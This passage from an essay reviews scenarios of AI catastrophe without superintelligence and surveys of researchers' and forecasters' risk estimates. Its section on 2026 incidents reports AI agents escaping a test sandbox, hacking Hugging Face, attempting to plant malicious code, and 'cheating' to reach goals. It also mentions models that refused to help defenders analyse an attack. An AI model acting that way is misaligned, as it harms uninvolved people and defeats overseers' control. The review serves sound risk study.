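Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business, but the ending stays the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, switching off one dangerous system or reforming one company wouldn't help much, because a competitor would take its place. Critch wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as give each system better goals.

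The story is weakest on what happens to the companies' owners. If each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, they would own an extremely productive economy and would presumably spend some of the proceeds on keeping the air breathable. Critch avoids this problem by making the companies' real objectives "large and opaque networks of parameters" that people tuned for productive business practices. So competition speeds things up, but ordinary misalignment still causes much of the damage. This makes the story a weaker argument that aligning each system would not be enough, but a better example of the belief in catastrophic misalignment.

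### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require badly behaved AI. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't function without people. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because someone needs their work. Governments educate their citizens and listen to them partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

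That dependence ends if AI can do the work better or more cheaply. People then earn less, so their spending has less influence on what companies make. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes losses elsewhere harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

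Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but decide very little, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities. They regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

None of this requires AI systems to collude or suddenly become much more capable. It may not even require misalignment in the usual sense, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts such dangers under systemic risk, a separate category from misuse and misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, so that an economy becomes misaligned when it stops giving people what they want. On the narrower definition, someone who feared only this route would believe in AI catastrophe without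 quite believing in catastrophic misalignment.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual scenarios also differ from the usual ones in how the disaster happens. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or does irreparable damage. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

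Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers can get into household devices, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries too busy with their own crises to cooperate go to war.

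This could happen with less capable AI than Christiano's or Critch's scenarios require, but it also involves less misalignment, because criminals, governments and careless companies cause most of the trouble, often with AI that does what they tell it to. It is also doubtful that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following centuries.

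People in these scenarios put up surprisingly little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' accounts only makes things worse. He expects political movements, changes of attitude and serious social conflict, any of which could slow or redirect the technology. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They argue that resistance would be difficult because pressure on one part of society spreads to the others, including the governments that might step in. But governments start with an advantage, since they can impose a rule on every company in the country at once, and voters who were losing their jobs would have an obvious reason to demand one while their votes still counted. Jedlička's objection is therefore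 a reason to think gradual disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Superintelligence by another name?

A sceptic might say that these scenarios do assume superintelligence, but spread across many machines. Christiano's influence-seeking systems eventually outthink whoever is trying to catch them. In Critch's scenario, companies run an economy that no regulator can follow, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with or outperform humans in nearly all cognitive work. Christiano says the danger exists whether the reasoning happens in one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents." Such an economy might well outperform tens of thousands of experts, as Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence requires.

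This objection is strong, since nobody who thinks AI will remain a mediocre assistant can believe in the production web. But the scenarios differ in how capable AI must be and in where the wrong goals are.

| Scenario | What the AI must be able to do | Where the wrong goals are |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: bad proxies | Pursue measurable goals better than people can | In many AI systems |
| Christiano: influence-seeking | Understand its situation and hide its aims | In some AI systems |
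| Critch: production web | Run whole companies without people | In automated companies |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | Do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people | In institutions, even if each AI system obeys |
| Kasirzadeh: accumulated disruption | Automate many jobs and help with hacking, deception and surveillance | Mostly in people who misuse AI |

AI can replace people without surpassing the best of them. A company might replace an accountant with software that is slightly worse at accounting if the software costs a hundredth as much, works all night and can run in a thousand copies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI for stories, pictures and analysis because it is cheap and adapts to the individual, even though the best humans could still improve on the results. AGI, or something close to it, would be enough for most of their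 argument that humans could gradually lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies ways that AI could cause disaster, likewise lists the AI's competence as "variable" for gradual loss of control.

If combined output were enough to make a whole economy one superintelligence, the human economy would also qualify, because it already does things that no group of ten thousand experts could do or fully understand. Superintelligence would then have existed for centuries, and there would be nothing left to forecast. People who doubt S usually doubt that anyone will build a system far more intelligent than we are. They can consistently fear an enormous workforce of fairly ordinary artificial minds.

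It is consistent to expect a misalignment catastrophe but not superintelligence, but it requires an unusual view of where AI progress will stop. Someone who expects AI to run every company will probably also expect it to do AI research, and then has to explain why that research wouldn't produce something much more intelligent. That may be part of why people who hold this position are so hard to find.

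### How specialists divided up the risk

People working on AI safety were already worried about several scenarios in 2020. That August, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause.

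In one scenario, labelled "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two others came from Christiano's post. The remaining two were a war that AI had made possible or worse, and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. The "Superintelligence" scenario, the best known in the field, thus had no clear lead over the rest, and 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for it since first getting involved in the subject.

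The respondents behind these medians disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents also weren't sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey doesn't show that these researchers thought catastrophe could happen without superintelligence. A slow takeover by many superintelligent systems would have fallen under one of the other headings, and Clarke and colleagues admit that "Superintelligence" was probably a bad name for the scenario. The 69% may have thought only that something else would happen first. Because everyone had to assume a catastrophe, the shares also don't measure how likely one is. The respondents were mostly people who worked on the risks of AI, and they answered before most of the progress that now shapes the debate. The survey is useful mainly as a record of how far the field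 had moved away from a single catastrophe scenario by 2020.

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), looked at nearer and mostly smaller harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

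The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments did nothing new about AI. The study has separate categories for misuse and misalignment, plus one that mixes them.

| Risk | Source of the harm | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People misusing AI | 21.0% | 12% |
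| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |

The 17% is the 9% plus the eight percentage points by which the experts thought safeguards would reduce the risk. The experts seem to have been slightly more worried about misuse than misalignment, but the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

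"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. This is a much lower threshold than in the arguments about extinction, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that experts who volunteer may be unusually worried. Misalignment was among the risks the panel disagreed about most. The experts were not asked whether superintelligence would exist by 2030, so we can't tell from their answers how many feared misalignment without it.

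### The incidents of 2026

New evidence about what misaligned AI does outside the laboratory came in July 2026, the month after that study appeared. OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment it believed was highly isolated. An agent running on those models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to pursue its goal in the test, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

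Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejects the word "rogue". In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he says that the agent did what it was asked to do and that its way out was "to cheat, basically." His account still fits Christiano's first scenario, which is about systems that cheat to reach a measurable target. The agent attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and it didn't need to hate anyone or want power for its own sake to do so.

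On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

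The conditions made bad behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that it had also set up the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution. This pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) because they didn't think models with alignment training needed telling. Even so, AISI said the behaviour showed signs of being new and potentially deceptive, and that it had not expected anything so extensive or severe.

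These incidents are good evidence that AI well short of superintelligence can pursue a goal in ways its developers didn't intend and at the expense of strangers, but much weaker evidence that such conduct leads to catastrophe. In Christiano's second scenario, failures have to be widespread, simultaneous and irreparable. Hugging Face contained its attack, and AISI's security staff detected theirs.

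Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the break-in because the leading American models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data. Christiano had predicted that defences against sophisticated AI would have to be automated, which would expose them to the same training problems. He also worried that people who handled small failures well might never see a medium-sized one, and so might not act in time to prevent an irrecoverable one.

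## What surveys of AI researchers show

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. His evidence was that most of them thought it was a long way off. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are long-established, distinguished researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the research organisation AI Impacts. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

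In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who gave such dates weren't worried. By that logic, they said, people should also ignore climate change. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who warns about AI risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom, too, thought expert surveys put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as easily have been "75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable."

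Etzioni asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, and he treated their answers as evidence about whether AI was dangerous. That inference is reasonable for the 25% who said "never", at least for danger from superintelligence, but the other 75% could have held any view of the danger. Their dates affect how urgent the problem is, though a distant danger may still need early work. Two advocates of research on AI risk had already made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected advanced AI to arrive later than AI scientists tended to predict, but they wanted research on the risk to start anyway because they thought it would take several decades.

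Müller (also of Müller and Cannon) and Bostrom had already collected better evidence in 2012 and 2013, when they surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Then, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of its arrival, and the chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

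| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Existential catastrophe, given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

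The two groups most confident in superintelligence also gave the highest estimates of risk, which fits the idea that the beliefs go together. But the philosophy group's estimate of catastrophe was three times the Greek group's, even though the two groups gave nearly the same dates for human-level AI and were about equally confident in superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophers as often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy. Unlike the Greek researchers, the philosophers did little technical work and had attended a conference that Müller organised. He and Bostrom had also hosted the AGI conferences. The groups are too small, and differ in too many ways, to show which of these factors mattered.

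### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran much larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking when advanced AI would arrive and what dangers it might pose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 2022, with 738 respondents, and 2023, with 2,778. All of them had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in the 2023 survey, in a leading journal. The surveys' definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's: unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2060. In October 2023, the combined forecast gave the same chance by 2047.

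Although researchers brought their forecast forward by 13 years, their answers to the main question about outcomes did not become more pessimistic. The median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run result, with human extinction as the example, stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Part of the explanation is the wording. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and then say how good or bad it would be, so their answers measure conditional risk. Someone who used to expect HLMI in 2060 and now expects it in 2047 can keep the same estimate of that risk. ChatGPT, which came out between the two rounds, seems to have persuaded many researchers that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, but not that advanced AI would be more dangerous.

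Arguably, the conditional risk should have risen too, because researchers have less time to learn how to align HLMI if it comes sooner. Any such effect was too small to show up in the averages, or something else outweighed it. The two rounds also had mostly different respondents, since AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publications or conferences in 2023. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had much the same opinions as the full sample.

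HLMI need not be superintelligence, because a machine could be slightly better than human workers at everything without greatly exceeding the best of them. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. An outcome could also be "extremely bad" without misalignment. A researcher who feared that a dictator would use HLMI to enslave everyone could have given the same answer as one who feared that the machines would do it themselves.

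Other questions dealt more directly with misalignment. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Of these, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. This is something like accepting part of C while doubting the practical half of R. Respondents were less convinced by instrumental convergence. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median estimate below even odds.

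In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many of them would fall on the border between cells in a four-cell table like the one at the start.

AI Impacts collected answers for its 2024 survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. This time the risk estimates also rose. On a direct question about the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%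 on the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, because people like round numbers and a great many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. Across three versions of the question in 2023, about 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 51% in 2024. Respondents to the direct question also weren't told to assume HLMI, so some of the rise could come from greater confidence that powerful AI is coming, with no change in how dangerous they think it would be.

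### Which researchers worry more

In the 2023 data, the large group of researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Their median answer to the direct extinction questions was also higher, at 10%, compared with 5% for researchers educated in North America or Europe. But on the conditional question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. This would make sense if the Asian-educated researchers were more confident that powerful AI will arrive but no more pessimistic about its effects. The evidence is weak, however, because so many answers were 5% or 10%.

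Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave higher answers on the extinction questions, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought about them little. A table in Grace and colleagues' appendix shows a much bigger gap on the conditional question, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but there must be a mistake somewhere. Those shares would amount to about 1,000 people, and only about 1,030 in the whole sample gave such outcomes a chance of at least 10%. That would leave almost none among the roughly 970 who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. Another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5%. The smaller difference, 9% against 5%, is safer to use.

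Grace and colleagues say that even a real gap would be hard to interpret. Thinking about a topic presumably improves a person's judgement of it, but people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar pattern with specific ideas in a smaller survey of 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a large machine learning conference. Field told them to count AI as AGI if it was better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, which is close to superintelligence in one broad area. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

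Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. One respondent summed up the first view by writing that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal". Bostrom used "orthogonal" to mean that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, whereas this respondent meant that it might have no goals at all.

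The clusters are about what goals AI would have and whether people could stop it, so they divide people over C. The statement closest to S was "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" (ML is machine learning), and it is not among the statements that Field identified as most strongly correlated with each other. In this sample, then, people's views on goals and control seem to have predicted their fears better than their views on whether existing methods could produce AGI.

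The averages for different professions give another impression.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

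Safety researchers were both more confident in existing methods and far more worried than the other groups. But they made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the study. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. At most, their answers show that the two beliefs go together in that programme. Academics and industry researchers, who made up the large majority of the sample, barely differed on either belief, so comparing their averages shows little.

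The statement about existing methods is also a poor test of the capability belief, because someone may expect AGI to come from methods that nobody has invented yet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Two thirds said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, yet 52% said that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. The second statement in Field's table is flawed because it combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. It would therefore correlate with fear of AI even if expected dates did not.

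Field asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". He reports that people who saw AI as a tool preferred shorter timelines, which means they wanted AGI sooner, not necessarily that they expected it sooner. People who think AI is easy to control would naturally want it sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

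Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence, an idea from AI safety, were more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. He may be right, but people who already fear AI are also the most likely to read about its dangers, which could produce the same correlation. When he gave his respondents short texts on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed.

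### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and uncertain their views are, and excludes other ways of framing the risks. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world and asked them an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, a category that included any worry about keeping AI in line with human interests.

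This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance can still be more worried about fake news, which already exists. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any scenario about AI with the wrong goals. A question about the single biggest worry counts only the people who put catastrophe first. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, likewise warned that the 3% figure didn't give a complete picture, because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

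O'Donovan and colleagues go further and take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. They infer what people expect from what they fear, which is the reverse of Etzioni's mistake. Their own survey included a question about expectations, and although it didn't define AGI, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed.

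O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same people both questions, so they could compare the answers. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. (The overall totals suggest that these figures cover existential risk alone.) Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The link between expecting AGI and worrying about existential risk is strong in relative terms, but 95% of the people who thought AGI was coming were more worried about something else. They were also much more likely than the doubters to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so believing in AGI seems to have made some researchers more afraid but a larger number more eager.

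The public is more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and compared this with 28% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Half of the AI Impacts respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or less, which few people would call "somewhat likely".

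Researchers know much more than the public about what AI can do, so being well informed about AI apparently isn't what makes people expect the worst. The comparison is rough, though. Someone who ticks "somewhat likely" in an online poll has probably thought about the question for less time than someone who writes down a percentage, and may be expressing a general dislike of AI.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

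Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). In particular, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism.

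The assumption Dietterich disliked is useful for comparing the two beliefs, since it separates how dangerous HLMI would be from whether anyone will build it. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of how people report the results. If a researcher gives HLMI only a 20% chance of ever existing, a headline that leaves out the condition makes the risk look five times as high as she thinks it is. The direct extinction questions avoid this problem, but van Erven's objection still applies to them, because nobody knows what sort of AI the respondents were imagining.

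AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the survey, deals mainly with the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and most participants could earn $50. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and 95% of those reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The most telling result is that the median estimate of the risk of extinction was still 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. Grace adds that researchers educated in Asia, who gave higher estimates, were less likely than average to take part.

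She makes a good case that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues have a weaker defence against this concern, since only 4.3% of the 99,516 researchers they invited ended up in the analysis, and they paid nobody. Neither defence is enough to establish a correlation, because a survey can measure researchers' typical estimate of the risk accurately and still be wrong about how two beliefs are related.

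Unrelated beliefs can look related in a survey if some people refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused when Müller and Bostrom approached him, writing that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and the questionnaire a waste of time. In the invented group from earlier, 20 people held both beliefs, 30 only the capability belief, 20 only the risk belief, and 30 neither, so the beliefs were unrelated. If half of the 30 who hold neither refuse to answer, 20 of the 35 doubters of superintelligence who reply hold the risk belief (57%), compared with 20 of the 50 people who expect superintelligence (40%). People who expect superintelligence then seem less likely to hold the risk belief. If instead everyone who holds both beliefs replies but only half of everybody else does, the figures become 40% for the doubters and 57% for the believers, and the beliefs appear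 to go together.

The wording of a question can change the answers at least as much as real disagreement does. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are nearly the same thing, but in 2023 the date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Among those asked about tasks, the forecast was 17 years away when people had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they had to name a probability for a given year.

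Wording also affects the answers to the risk questions. In 2023, respondents gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or something similar. A different set of respondents gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. The question about control is closest to misalignment, so anybody comparing surveys has to allow for a factor of two from the wording alone.

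### Dates and risks in the same person

Most of these results compare one group or one year with another, so they don't show whether the individuals who expect powerful AI soonest also fear it most. Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast date moved earlier and the average conditional risk fell, but within each round the people who gave early dates might still have been the most frightened. The American poll has the same limitation. If 53% of people think AI is likely to destroy humanity and 63% think it is likely to escape control, the share who think both could be anywhere from 16% to 53%.

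Grace and colleagues do not report a correlation between respondents' dates for HLMI and their risk estimates, though they have the data to calculate one. About 1,700 of their 2023 respondents gave both a date and a conditional risk. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the anonymised answers are public and that Tom Adamczewski has written open-source code for analysing them.

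A correlation of this kind has been measured in a much smaller and more unusual group, 59 people attending a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Those who gave earlier AGI dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). With so few people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

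The link between the two beliefs may be stronger than this figure suggests. No respondent at the summit put AGI later than 2045, and a group without sceptics would tend to show a weaker link than a broader one. The question also covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, which would further weaken the measured link.

The wording of the risk question could also exaggerate the connection. Respondents estimated the risk by 2100 without being told to assume AGI. Someone who expects AGI early is more confident that it will arrive this century, and so would give a higher total risk even with the same view of its dangers. This effect should be small in a sample where nearly everyone expects AGI by 2045, but much larger in one that included people who doubt AGI will arrive before 2100.

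The summit's guests also disagreed about how much to spend on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Overall, the guests leaned slightly towards less, though outsiders might expect them to be fixated on misalignment. Some of them may have thought that preventing such a takeover already got plenty of money compared with other problems. 73% wanted more work on the danger that people would use AI to seize power.

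Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which belief came first. One researcher might conclude that AGI is near and then start to worry about it. Another might start out worried, take a job in AI safety, and come to expect AGI soon because her new colleagues do. Both would give the same survey answers, so telling them apart would require surveying the same people more than once.

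## What forecasters say when capability is held fixed

AI Impacts told researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, then collected their forecasts. Conditional forecasts like these remove disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming, so any remaining disagreement must be about something else.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an invented example of a dispute that rests almost entirely on one forecast. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks it is 40%. Both put the chance at 90% if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it doesn't. But Alice gives that growth a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. The growth scenario accounts for nearly all of Bob's 40% (0.44 × 0.90 = 0.396). Once they found out whether the growth had happened, they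 would more or less agree about extinction.

Forecasting studies since 2022 have mostly found that how much people fear AI does not closely match how powerful they expect it to become, although the result depends on what counts as "powerful".

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with FRI, reports that the 169 forecasters included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurately predicting short-range world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

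The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected. The five-year difference seems too small to explain the eightfold difference in their forecasts of extinction. But near-term forecasts can't rule out capability as the explanation, because people who agree about 2030 can still disagree about 2070.

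The experts also estimated higher risks from nuclear weapons and biological threats than the superforecasters did, so some of their pessimism was not specific to AI. The gap was much wider for AI, though.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't tried very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", who might just build robot arms.

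### Eight weeks of arguing

FRI's second attempt, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It involved far fewer people than the first attempt and took much more of each person's time. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

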